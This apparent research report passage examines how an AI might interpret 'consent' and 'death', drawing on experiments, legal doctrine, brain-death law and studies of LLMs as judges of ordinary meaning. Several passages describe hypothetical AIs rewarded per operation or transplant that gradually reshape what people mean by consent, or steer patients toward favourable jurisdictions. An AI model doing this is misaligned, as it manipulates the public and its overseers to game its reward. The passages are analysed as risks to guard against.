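The third experiment fits the conclusion less well. In its story, Jessica, a hospital patient, lets Sam sell her precious bracelet. Participants rated her consent lower when she hadn't thought about it, but they also considered her less *able* to think in that version, although the story described her as perfectly capable. The experiment therefore didn't fully separate the ability to think about a decision from actually doing so. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers also excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing questions about the story.

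That experiment does show that judgments about consent have consequences. When Jessica had thought it through, 81 percent of participants said the bracelet now belonged to the innocent buyer. The share fell to 57 percent when she could have thought about it but didn't, and to 21 percent when her medication left her unable to.

More worryingly, the table shows that in the first two experiments, the average rating for someone who couldn't weigh the options was still above 4, the midpoint of the scale. An AI that strictly followed average usage would let a surgeon operate on a man who couldn't understand the choice.

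### The law's distinction

Courts often say that consent obtained by fraud is no consent at all, but an old common-law distinction comes close to what Sommers's participants thought. A lie about the act itself, as when a doctor claims to be doing one procedure and does another, is called *fraud in the factum* and defeats consent. *Fraud in the inducement* is a lie about a side issue that gives someone a reason to agree, and it leaves consent in place.

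Courts don't apply the distinction consistently. The lie about Marvin's insurance looks like fraud in the inducement, yet Sommers lists surgery among the areas where the law generally treats fraud as invalidating consent. She also describes two New York kidnapping cases. In 1888, a court convicted a man who had lured a young woman onto a ship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. In the second case, two years later, the victim was a man who boarded a ship to Mexico for a railway job that was supposed to pay 35 dollars a month but really paid one. The court called this "a shabby trick, but not a crime". Both victims knew they were boarding a ship, and both had believed a lie about the work.

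Critics say that the distinction depends on how someone describes the act. A lie about HIV concerns a side issue if the act is described as sex, but it concerns the act itself if the act is described as sex without a risk of HIV. Arizona's definition of sexual assault covers victims who were deceived about "the nature of the act". Sommers warns that if a legislature used this phrase to punish people who lie about having HIV, jurors might acquit them, because many of her participants thought the victim knew that the act was sex.

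The philosopher Tom Dougherty avoids the problem by holding that a lie about any dealbreaker prevents valid consent. *Not What I Agreed To* contrasts this with the natural reaction that some lies are much worse than others. Many people would call sex by impersonation an assault but consider sex after a milder deception consensual, even if the deceived person would have refused had they known the truth.

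### When usage and doctrine disagree

Legal scholars have debated whether the law should follow ordinary usage. Paul Robinson and Joshua Kleinfeld argue that criminal law should reflect ordinary people's sense of justice, partly because people are less willing to obey laws that seem unfair to them. Sommers replies that a community's views can be wrong. She thinks the ordinary view of consent may be wrong because it applies a single standard of what matters to everybody, while the point of consent is to let people decide that for themselves. Brett cared about teaching the students, so it seems odd to tell him that the body part was what mattered.

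Her objection is strong when an AI is about to act on someone. Asking Marvin is meant to establish whether he accepts the operation on its real terms, and he doesn't. If an AI assistant knew about the lie and accepted his yes, it would be using "consent" as most people do, but Marvin would still get a bill he had tried to avoid.

Supporters of ordinary usage can answer that the AI should use *all* ethical words as ordinary speakers do. Those speakers strongly condemned the lies, so an AI that was also told to be honest would have to correct the doctor. This answer works for Marvin, but it works less well if the AI's instructions mention only consent, as a rule about medical records might.

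Often the AI doesn't have to choose between ordinary usage and legal doctrine. It can tell Marvin that his insurance won't pay and ask him again, and his new answer will be valid under both. If it can't ask again, it could go ahead only when the person has consented in both the ordinary and the legal sense. Neither sense is always stricter. Sommers notes that in most US states it isn't rape to obtain sex through a non-physical threat, such as the threat to reveal a secret, although her participants saw little consent in that case.

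This kind of caution doesn't help once the operation is over and Marvin asks an AI whether he consented. One of Sommers's participants had been in Marvin's position. A doctor had lied to him about coverage, and he thought he might have grounds to sue, but he still felt he had consented of his own free will. Sommers suspects that many victims of fraud give up legal claims for this reason. An AI that answered Marvin with ordinary usage alone would encourage him to do the same. A better answer would be that most people would probably call this consent, but a court might not.

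### How to measure ordinary meaning

An AI can follow ordinary usage only if it or its developers can find out what that usage is. American judges have the same problem, because they normally read a law's words in their everyday sense unless the context shows they are technical terms. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested in court that the most useful method might be to poll 100 ordinary English speakers. Judges more often rely on intuition and a dictionary, and occasionally on surveys or a corpus, a large database of real texts.

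Each method has a weakness. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) cites surveys by Kevin Tobia, which found that dictionaries don't always capture how ordinary people understand legal texts. A corpus shows how often a word occurs and which words surround it. It could show that people constantly write about signing consent forms, but writers rarely discuss whether someone like Marvin has consented, and the lack of such discussion isn't evidence for either answer. Researchers can ask about Marvin directly in a survey, but the results for Sophia's bunion show how much the wording matters.

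In 2024, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta added a new method: asking language models for the ordinary meaning of a word. He first used it in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, where the judges had to consider whether a contractor who put a trampoline into the ground in a family's back garden had been "landscaping", which his insurance covered. In a separate opinion, he argued that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they are trained on a wide range of writing, from novels to gossip magazines and comment threads. He used the method again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, which depended on whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. By then he was more cautious, and wrote that models "may well serve a valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other tools.

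### Whether models' answers match people's

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested Newsom's idea on 138 insurance disputes. About 1,300 Americans had already judged whether the policy covered the loss, with around 30 answers for each dispute. The study put the same disputes to 15 language models and worded each question in nine ways. For example, it asked whether the loss was covered, whether it was *not* covered, and whether the model disagreed that it was covered.

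A reliable model would give the same verdict on a dispute each time, but this happened in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models gave the same verdict in all 138 disputes on the simplest question. GPT-4's verdicts came closest to people's. With the simplest wording and the best possible cutoff between "covered" and "not covered", it predicted the majority's verdict 83 percent of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61 percent of the time. GPT-4 also made some striking mistakes. In one dispute, a policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water, and an artist's bathtub cracked and leaked paint. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17 percent of people did.

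These figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. All the models tested are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose ones that, except for GPT-4, had little training beyond text prediction and following instructions. Some of the nine wordings contain double negatives that also confuse people. But leaving out the four most troublesome wordings raised the share of unanimous verdicts to only 33 percent. The researchers worry that a lawyer could keep rewording a question until the model gave the answer the client wanted.

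Older models also had the opposite fault of ignoring changes in wording that mattered. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared people with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1. The models matched people's judgments on 30 existing moral scenarios. The researchers then changed a few words. People thought it was wrong to set traps for stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while some of the models' ratings hardly changed. The models may have recognised the original scenarios from their training data. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) raises the same worry about earlier studies in which models and people agreed closely on when someone has broken a rule, such as a ban on wearing shoes in a flat.

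Even if a model's answers are stable, they might not reflect ordinary usage. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that models draw more on what people *say* about words, in sources such as dictionaries and textbooks, than on how people use them. For consent, the two could differ widely. Legal and philosophical texts repeat that fraud destroys consent, but most people who read about Marvin thought he had consented. A model might therefore present the textbook view as the ordinary one. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, mention the related possibility that models have learned to think more like experts than like ordinary people.

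A more recent paper, *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), found a difference of this kind. It tested whether models share a human tendency to think less of victims who had agreed to something beforehand. None of the models tested, which included versions of ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5, did so. The models therefore failed to reproduce ordinary judgment, though most people would probably call the difference an improvement. A developer who wants ordinary usage has to decide whether to correct it.

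Models can also make usage look more uniform than it is. Almeida and colleagues repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. The models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less. Researchers sometimes remove the variation themselves. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for example, pools the answers of 132 people into a single "survey respondent" to compare them with models. Pooling is reasonable for measuring an average, but an AI that treats an average as a word's meaning would miss that a third of people didn't put Marvin's consent above the midpoint.

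### Undefined words in developers' guidance

Developers already rely on undefined ethical words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how AI companies train models on constitution-like documents full of deliberately ambiguous principles, with words such as "biased" and "legitimate". Almeida and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this with Claude 2.1. The model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles, and Anthropic used the results for further training.

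If a principle doesn't define its words, the model applies them in whatever sense it has learned. That sense may be close to ordinary usage, but the procedure doesn't check whether it is. The procedure can also reinforce a mistake. If a model treats a signature as always enough for consent, it will leave that assumption in its answers when it revises them, and it is then trained on those answers.

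Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman argue in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024) that principles of this kind are too vague to guide a model, because people can agree on a word and still disagree about what to do. They propose asking people what they pay attention to when they make a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about a specific situation, such as how a chatbot should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It turns each answer into a value, written as a short description of what to attend to. Other participants then judge whether someone who moved from one of these values to another would have become wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 percent felt that the process represented them well.

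A nurse asked about consent might say that she notices whether a patient can explain the main risk in his own words, and whether he looks at a relative before he answers. An AI can learn much more from this than from "respect consent", and it would have helped the hospital robot that couldn't tell a free signature from a forced one. But such descriptions also contain ordinary words, and people may disagree about what counts as explaining a risk. The judgments about wisdom also go beyond ordinary usage, since they concern how people *should* approach a choice. And the interviewer is a language model, so it may steer people towards its own way of putting things.

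### An AI that changes the usage it follows

If usage determines what a word means, anyone who changes the usage changes the meaning. One person can rarely do this, but an AI that talks with millions of people might.

It could happen without anyone intending it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a word has several legitimate readings and a model settles on one. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand. People and institutions do this all the time too, but a model does it for far more people, who often treat its answer as final, and nobody can appeal against its reading as they could against a court's. Other people and systems may then reuse the answer until the alternative readings disappear.

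A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose an AI always gives the majority's view on whether patients like Marvin have consented, and that each year a tenth of the people who disagree with it change their minds. If p is the share of people who hold the majority view, then the share a year later is

p + 0.1(1 − p)

If 66 percent of people start out thinking that Marvin consented, 88 percent will think so after ten years. When opinion is closely divided, a small difference at the start determines which view spreads. If 51 percent think that a certain lie leaves consent intact, the share rises to 83 percent in ten years, but if only 49 percent think so, the AI takes the other side and the share falls to 17 percent. A survey of 50 people, like several of those that Sommers ran, is too small to distinguish 49 percent from 51. The tenth is an invented figure, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues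 describe the risk without measuring how quickly models change usage.

The danger is greater if the AI gains from the change. Suppose it earns a point for every operation a patient consents to, and that 100 patients a year would refuse if they understood the price. As long as people think consent requires knowing the price, the AI earns nothing by operating on these patients without telling them. If people come to think a signature is enough, it can earn 100 more points a year without treating anybody better. It could bring about this change without lying, by calling every signed form "consent", choosing examples in which nobody mentions money, and answering doubtful cases in its own favor. Each reply would be a defensible use of a word that people already use loosely. So ordinary usage, which was supposed to stop an AI from redefining words for its own benefit, protects against sudden redefinitions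 better than against gradual ones.

The rigid reading, which fixes a word's meaning by its usage at the time of the instruction, removes this particular incentive. If "consent" means what people meant by it in 2026, the AI gains nothing by changing what they mean by it in 2036. But this works only if the AI doesn't expect new instructions. If each instruction takes its meaning from usage in the year it is given, an AI that expects one in 2030 has a reason to influence usage before then.

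The AI also needs evidence of what people meant in 2026. It can't simply ask them in 2036, because by then its own conversations may have affected their answers, and much of what they read may come from AI systems. Developers could reduce this problem by running large surveys before deploying a system and keeping the results where the system can't alter them. But no survey will cover every case. Someone in 2036 might let a personal AI agree to medical treatment on their behalf, and few people in 2026 have a settled view on whether that is consent. The AI would have to extend the 2026 usage itself, and could again choose the extension that suits it.

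Even if the evidence were perfect, freezing the usage of 2026 would preserve its faults, including people's readiness to say that Marvin consented. It would also lose much of what made ordinary usage attractive, because a patient in 2036 who asks an AI to get her consent first will expect it to use the word as she does. If people have by then decided, for good reasons and without any help from the AI, that a lie about money invalidates consent, an AI that kept the old meaning would let the doctor go ahead despite such a lie.

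Developers might try to allow for this by having the AI accept only changes in usage that it didn't cause. The AI would then have to estimate how people would speak if it had never talked to them. That requires a causal model of how a whole society's language changes, which is much harder to build than a model of how patients respond to a drug. The AI would also need to be honest about its own influence, even when it gains by understating that influence.

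## Deferring to law and institutions, tested on death

Developers could instead have an AI defer to the institutions that settle what a word means. An AI that talks with millions of people can gradually change how they speak, but it can't amend a statute that way, because a statute has a fixed, dated text and legislators have to vote on any change. Deference also keeps some decisions away from an AI that has a stake in them. For example, a hospital's AI that earns a point for every transplant shouldn't decide which patients are dead.

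When a concept has no sharp natural boundary, the law usually sets a criterion and names who applies it. Nobody becomes an adult overnight, so legislatures pick an age and officials check birth certificates. Similarly, state law in the United States sets the criterion for death, and doctors decide whether a patient meets it.

### The core and the penumbra

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) explains why a criterion needs someone to apply it. He imagines a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that every general word in a rule has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones, which resemble the standard case in some ways but not in others. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra.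 Logic can't settle these cases, because a judge has to classify the object before deducing anything from the rule. Someone has to take responsibility for the classification, and Hart thinks a sound decision depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

Hart also describes how a judge can get this wrong. The judge notes that a car runs on land, can carry a person and moves under its own power, and treats these features as the definition of a vehicle. The rule then bans an electric toy car and allows bicycles, regardless of the effect on people in the park. An AI that applied a fixed definition without regard to its effects would make the same mistake. Hart accepts that judges sometimes have good reason to keep to a word's obvious meaning. In criminal law, for example, it may be fairer to punish people only for what an ordinary person would take the rule to forbid. But he counts that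 as a social policy too.

His critic Lon Fuller thought that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so in ordinary speech it is clearly a vehicle. Fuller argued that nobody could know whether the rule excluded it without asking what the rule was for.

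Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI to cancel all treatment for patients who have died. One of them is an organ donor whom doctors have declared brain-dead, and a ventilator is keeping the organs usable until the surgeons arrive. The donor is legally dead, but the manager only wanted to stop treatment that no longer served anyone. If the AI checks only the donor's legal status, it will turn off the ventilator and ruin the organs.

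### How American law came to define death

Doctors used to declare death when a person had no breath or heartbeat. Ventilators and cardiopulmonary resuscitation then let them keep hearts beating in people with catastrophic brain injuries, and it became unclear whether these patients were dead. In 1968 a Harvard committee chaired by the anaesthesiologist Henry Beecher described their condition as irreversible coma, which people now call brain death. Such patients don't respond to anything. They can't move or breathe unaided, and they have lost the reflexes that depend on the brain stem, the lowest part of the brain.

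In Scientific American's *The Legal Definition of Death Needs to Be Clearer*, the neurologist Ariane Lewis writes that the committee saw no need for new statutes, because the law already left it to doctors to determine death. But families and hospitals went to court, and states began to pass differing laws. President Jimmy Carter and Congress asked a commission for guidance. The commission worked with lawyers' and doctors' associations and with what is now the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt.

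The result was the Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1981. It has two criteria, and a person who meets either of them is dead:

- the person's breathing and blood circulation have stopped irreversibly, or
- the person has irreversibly lost "all functions of the entire brain", and the brain stem counts as part of it.

Doctors must apply these criteria "in accordance with accepted medical standards". According to Bernat (2023), in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, most states enacted the text word for word or with small changes.

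The drafters left the tests for death to doctors so that the law wouldn't go out of date as medicine improved. They dropped the word "reasonable," which an earlier model law had used to describe medical standards, because it was unclear whose idea of reasonableness counted. But *Determination of Death by Neurologic Criteria in the United States* (2019) points out that they didn't specify who has to accept an "accepted" standard either. Nevada's Supreme Court faced this problem in 2015. The Harvard committee's standard had required a recording showing no electrical activity in the brain, while the American Academy of Neurology's usually relied on a bedside examination. The court sent the case back for evidence about which standard was the accepted one. Two years later, Nevada's legislature wrote the academy's guidelines into state law.

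Britain instead uses the loss of brain-stem function. Bernat writes that this criterion gives nearly the same results as the American one, differing mainly when an injury destroys the brain stem but spares the rest of the brain. Some academics have proposed that the permanent loss of consciousness and thought should be enough to count as death. Bernat calls this a radical redefinition, because it would classify people in a long-standing vegetative state as dead, although every country regards them as alive. In this report's terms, the British and American criteria are admissible readings of "death" for most people, but the loss of consciousness is not.

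Few deaths depend on the choice. Brain death accounts for less than 0.5 percent of deaths in the United States and about 2 percent of hospital deaths, according to *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024). An AI that deferred to the law would therefore get a clear answer in almost every case.

### A statute and a guideline that disagree

The statute's brain criterion is stricter than the tests doctors use. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, produces a hormone that limits how much water the body loses. Without enough of it, people develop diabetes insipidus. Bernat reports that up to half of the patients who meet the academy's criteria for brain death still release enough of the hormone to prevent this disorder. One explanation is that the hypothalamus often gets much of its blood from vessels outside the skull, so the swelling that cuts off blood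 to the rest of the brain may spare it. These patients pass every test for brain death, but they haven't lost *all* functions of the entire brain.

In 2023 the academy updated its guideline and reaffirmed that doctors may declare such patients dead. It considers their remaining hormonal function inconsequential. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, object that the guideline plainly conflicts with state law, which a medical society has no power to override. They would keep the legal standard and change the tests to match it. Ariane Lewis would instead change the statute to require only coma, the loss of brain-stem reflexes and the inability to breathe. She notes that no country makes doctors test for hormones.

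The academy also replaced "irreversible" with "permanent". Bernat explains that a function has stopped irreversibly if nobody could restore it with available technology, and permanently if it won't restart by itself and doctors won't try to restart it. A patient whose heart has just stopped, and who has refused resuscitation, may have lost circulation permanently but not irreversibly. Alexander Capron, who directed the commission's staff, told Bernat that they had used the two words interchangeably, and later said that they had meant "permanent". An AI that followed the exact wording might hold doctors to a standard the drafters never intended. But state legislators voted for the wording, not for what Capron had in mind.

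In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission set up a committee to redraft the act, with more than 100 outside observers. Its members agreed that the law should generally change when it differs from the best accepted medical practice. One option was to require the loss of the brain's major functions but not its minor ones. Another was to tighten the tests, for example by requiring scans that show no blood flow in the brain, but this would have reduced the number of organ donors.

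The commission paused the work in the autumn of 2023. Thumma and colleagues, who led the committee, write that a definition most people could accept needed more time and public deliberation. *The Enigma of Brain Death* argues instead that the committee ran into a scientific problem. The 1981 act rested on the false belief that the brain keeps the body working as a whole, so that the body soon dies without it. A 1998 review, cited in *Frequency of use of the religious exemption in New Jersey cases* (Son and Setta, 2018), found 175 bodies that had kept functioning for at least a week after brain death, four of them for more than a year.

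The groups involved also disagreed. A survey described by NYU Langone found that patient advocates wanted hospitals to get the family's consent before disconnecting a ventilator, which medical organisations opposed. In OPB's *Debate simmers over when doctors should declare brain death* (2024), one commissioner, the Vermont lawyer Peter Langrock, said that the act was working and that revising it would only make state laws less alike. The body that wrote the criterion has examined the conflict without resolving it, so an AI can't count on a new ruling soon.

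### Dead in California, alive in New Jersey

New Jersey's governor vetoed the uniform act because it made no allowance for people with religious objections to brain death, such as many ultra-Orthodox Jews and some Buddhists. A state bioethics commission then argued that the definition of death should rest on science but is ultimately a choice for society, partly influenced by religion. Under the state's 1991 law, a doctor may not declare brain death if there is reason to believe this would violate the patient's own religious beliefs. The doctor has to wait until the heart and breathing stop, and insurers can't refuse coverage in the meantime.

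As a result, two patients with identical injuries in the same New Jersey hospital can be classified differently, one as legally dead and the other as legally alive, because of what they believed. In the response-dependence schema, the legislature has added the patient to the people whose judgment counts.

Families seem to use the exemption rarely. Son and Setta interviewed 18 chaplains and ethics committee members at New Jersey hospitals. Five of them reported about 30 to 36 exemptions in total over five years. The true number is probably higher, since hospitals keep no records of exemptions and most of the people Son and Setta contacted didn't take part. About a fifth of those asked didn't know the exemption existed.

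Jahi McMath's case shows how a patient's status can change when she crosses a state line. In December 2013, doctors in Oakland, California, declared the 13-year-old brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family believed she was alive because her heart was still beating. *Re A (A Child) and the United Kingdom Code of Practice* describes how Judge Evelio Grillo ruled that she was dead under California law but let the family take her body, with the ventilator still running. California issued a death certificate. Her mother moved her to New Jersey, where doctors treated her as a living patient in a coma for four and a half years. She went through puberty there and died of abdominal complications in June 2018. New Jersey then issued a second death certificate, and both remain on record.

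Some people think California's doctors misdiagnosed Jahi McMath, in which case the two states were not both right by their own laws. *The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) reports that she sometimes responded to commands after the diagnosis, according to witnesses and home videos. It concludes that the diagnosis was a false positive, even though the doctors had followed the guidelines and four recordings of her brain's electrical activity and a blood-flow scan had supported their finding. If so, she never met California's criterion, and a court that relied on accepted medical standards got a fact wrong, as would an AI that deferred to the court.

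It is hard to estimate how often this happens. The academy long maintained that nobody had recovered brain function after a correct diagnosis of brain death, and in 2023 it acknowledged two false positives. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report the criticism that such a record is partly self-fulfilling, because hospitals usually remove support soon after the diagnosis. An AI trained on hospital records would have the same problem, because the records would include thousands of patients who died after doctors declared them brain-dead and almost none whose doctors had waited to see what would happen.

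### The Texas suit over testing

Most legal disputes over brain death begin after doctors have diagnosed it. In 2026 a Texas family went to court before the diagnosis, to stop doctors from testing for it. Relatives had found two-year-old Annelise Camp unconscious in a hotel pool on Memorial Day, and her heartbeat returned after about an hour. Doctors at Texas Children's Hospital said they had run out of treatments and advised testing her for brain death. Her parents wanted to give her more time and try treatments elsewhere, and said the test was against their religion.

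The hospital said it needed the test result to plan her care, which it had no immediate plans to end. It had asked 36 other facilities to take her. Thirty-five refused, and the other wanted a brain death test first. According to KTBB's *Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right*, Texas courts had apparently never ruled on whether families can refuse such a test. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group that also opposes the legal recognition of brain death, backed the parents. The Stanford bioethicist David Magnus argued that without a clear line between life and death, intensive care units would lose room for patients who could recover.

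Courts in other states disagree about whether doctors need consent for the apnea test, in which they disconnect the ventilator and watch whether rising carbon dioxide makes the patient breathe. Fitzsimmons and colleagues report that courts in Virginia and Nevada let doctors test without consent, while courts in Montana and Kansas required it. The academy considers the test safe when done properly and thinks doctors have a duty to find out whether a patient is alive. Critics answer that the patient is still legally alive when the test begins, and that the test can worsen a brain injury or cause death. A family should normally be able to refuse a risky procedure on a living patient, whereas testing a dead patient puts no living person at risk. But doctors can't establish whether the patient is alive without doing the test.

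The judge granted a temporary injunction, and the parents moved Annelise to a hospital in Louisiana. ABC News' *A 2-year-old at the center of a Texas brain-death dispute* (2026) reports that she died in early August, soon after her breathing tubes were removed. Her family didn't explain why they had ended life support. An injunction from a trial court doesn't bind other Texas courts, so the next family will face the same uncertainty.

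During those two months, an AI assisting the hospital should have treated her as alive, because no doctor had declared her dead. That would have been right even if the AI had been confident from her scans that she would fail the test. A deferring AI can predict what an authority will decide, but it shouldn't act as though the authority has already decided.

### Restoring blood flow in organ donors

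A dispute about the other criterion, the loss of circulation and breathing, became more urgent in November 2026. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons attach a pump to an organ donor a few minutes after the heart has stopped and a doctor has declared death. The pump restores blood flow to the organs, which keeps them in better condition. NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026) reports that more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant and that about 12 die each day because of the shortage.

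Critics say the procedure breaks the dead donor rule, under which surgeons may remove vital organs only from people who have died. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross argues that declaring death by the loss of circulation means nobody will try to restore circulation, but the surgeons then do so. Supporters answer that the patient has already died when the procedure begins. AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement by the association of organ procurement organisations, says the patient's own medical team determines death independently of the donation process. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the federal agency that oversees the system, considers the procedure ethical, and safe if surgeons do it properly.

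The wording of the 1981 act causes trouble for both sides. If "irreversible" means that nobody could restore circulation, the pump seems to show that the loss was reversible. If it means "permanent", the donor was dead only as long as nobody was going to restart circulation. Supporters have a better argument in Bernat's older view that the act should have had only one criterion, the loss of brain function. On that view, a stopped heart is evidence of death only because the brain soon stops working too. Restoring blood to the liver then wouldn't bring the donor back to life, provided no blood reaches the brain.

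Surgeons therefore clamp the vessels that lead to the head, but this doesn't always work. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who first reported such cases to the agency, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life when blood reached the brain. The agency's transplant network sent its members a safety notice in November 2025, and HRSA's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* refined that advice in 2026. On November 6, 2026, the network's board approved the first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on December 6. It calls on surgeons to cut open the clamped vessels as well, so that any blood getting past a clamp drains away. It also recommends against drugs that paralyse donors, which would hide any movement.

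Morgan says that most surgeons already do both the clamping and the cutting, and that the policy adds little protection. The bioethicist Matthew DeCamp objects that the network has regulated the procedure before settling whether it is acceptable. An AI that assisted with transplants could follow the new policy exactly and still not know whether the donor was dead, because the policy covers only how surgeons operate.

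### What a deferring AI has to find out

Suppose an AI keeps records for a chain of hospitals in several states, and someone asks it whether a patient on a ventilator is dead. It first needs to know which jurisdiction's law applies. This is normally the law where the patient is, not where the company has its headquarters or servers. It then has to find the legal authority there, which may be a statute, a court ruling that interprets the statute, or a medical standard the statute refers to. The law may also restrict who can make the decision. For example, Florida, New Jersey and Virginia require a doctor who specialises in neurology or critical care.

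Even among places that recognise brain death, the answer and what follows from it vary.

| Place | What happens when doctors find brain death |
|---|---|
| California | The patient is dead, but the hospital must give the family a reasonable period before ending support |
| New York | The patient is dead, and the hospital must reasonably accommodate religious or moral objections |
| Nevada | The patient is dead, and the hospital must end support within 24 hours, with an exception for some pregnancies |
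| New Jersey | Doctors can't declare death if it would violate the patient's religious beliefs |

The AI can avoid contradicting itself by recording death as a relation between a person, a jurisdiction and a time. In 2015, Jahi McMath was legally dead in California but not in New Jersey, and an AI can store both facts. But people's instructions rarely mention a jurisdiction. If her grandfather had left her money in a trust that ended at her death, the trustee's AI would still have had to choose whether to treat her as dead.

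It also matters why someone is asking. The commission behind the 1981 act wanted a single standard for all legal purposes, because it would be confusing for someone to be dead for one purpose and alive for another. An AI therefore shouldn't need separate definitions for inheritance, insurance and murder trials. But a mother who asks an AI whether her daughter is dead may want to know whether she will ever wake up, or whether their religion allows the family to stop treatment. "She is legally dead in California" doesn't answer either question. The AI could explain what the doctors found and what that means legally, and separately tell her that some religious traditions disagree with the legal definition.

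### Where deference fails

Deference gives no single answer when authorities conflict, and an AI might exploit this. Families in several Philadelphia cases have tried to move patients across the river to New Jersey, where the law favoured them. An AI rewarded for transplants could instead recommend transfers to states where hospitals can test for brain death without consent. It would obey every state's law and still influence who counts as dead. To prevent this, developers need to keep the AI's other goals from influencing the choice of jurisdiction.

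If medical practice departs from the statute, the AI has to decide which to follow. Suppose 100 patients pass the academy's tests for brain death, and half of them still release the hormone. An AI that follows the doctors will record 100 deaths, while one that reads the statute literally will record 50. The literal reading would cause confusion in hospitals, since no country has doctors check for the hormone. But following the doctors lets a professional body loosen a legal requirement without a vote. It still seems better for everyday records, because patients, families and courts have long relied on the doctors' practice. In a lawsuit about this conflict, the AI should point out the discrepancy and leave the ruling to the court.

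An authority can also be unjust. Legislatures once denied that slaves were persons, and a deferring AI would have agreed with them. A government could declare political prisoners legally dead to take their property or organs. Hart, who separates law from morals, points out that a master's legal rights over his slaves were real legal rights, though this didn't make them just. An AI can likewise report accurately that the government counts the prisoners as dead and still refuse to help remove their organs. But to judge the removal wrong, it needs some basis other than the government's law, so deference can't be its only method.

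Finally, some cases may have no legal ruling. Some people pay companies to preserve their brains after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them or run a working copy of the brain on a computer. On Bernat's definition of "irreversible", a preserved person is dead, because nobody can restore the brain's functions with current technology. It is less clear whether the functions have stopped permanently, because that requires that nobody will try to restart them, and these customers are paying for someone to try. Changing "irreversible" to "permanent" may therefore fit today's hospitals best but make preserved brains harder to classify. Neither word settles the status of a computer emulation, since that also depends on whether someone can survive as a copy. An AI could reason about such cases by analogy with existing law, but it should say that this is its own reasoning and not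 a ruling.

### Bringing legal methods into AI

Some researchers want AI developers to borrow the methods courts and legislatures use to handle unclear rules, as well as their verdicts. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, Luxi He and colleagues (2025) point out that developers govern models with principles in ordinary language, which different readers can apply differently. Higher courts review how judges read a rule, and legislatures can rewrite it, but the usual methods for training models include nothing comparable.

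He and colleagues test two remedies. The first copies how legislatures and agencies revise their rules. A program looks for rules that lead a panel of "reasonable interpreters", played by language models, to different verdicts, and rewrites those rules to reduce the disagreement. The second copies the canons judges use to interpret laws, such as reading an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. The rule stays the same, but the model gets instructions on how to read it. In tests on 5,000 scenarios drawn from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, both remedies made the interpreters' judgments significantly more consistent.

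Consistency is valuable because people can't plan around a rule that means something different each time, but it doesn't show that the interpreters are right. A panel could wrongly but unanimously agree that any signed form proves consent. Models trained on similar text may also agree more than people would. Some rules are vague for a good reason. The drafters of the 1981 act left "accepted medical standards" open so that doctors could improve their tests, and a program that minimised disagreement might have replaced the phrase with the tests used in 1981.

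In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), Noam Kolt and colleagues place this work in a wider field with three projects: making AI systems comply with laws passed by legitimate institutions, using methods of legal interpretation to guide how the systems reason, and using legal concepts as models for making them reliable and trustworthy. Much of the first project comes from *Law-Following AI* (2025), in which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that involve breaking important laws. They worry about "AI henchmen" that would commit crimes for whoever controls them. They also argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights.

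A law-following surgical robot would refuse to remove a heart before a doctor had declared death. This is a useful limit, especially if the robot's owner profits from the transplant. But it gives little guidance on restoring blood flow in donors who have been declared dead, because experts disagree about whether the declaration still holds.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a different source of authority in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of a general assistant, and not simply the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity as a whole. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. They don't need to share values, as long as they can accept the same rules for living together. For an AI in a hospital, those people would include patients, families,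 doctors, religious groups and people waiting for organs.

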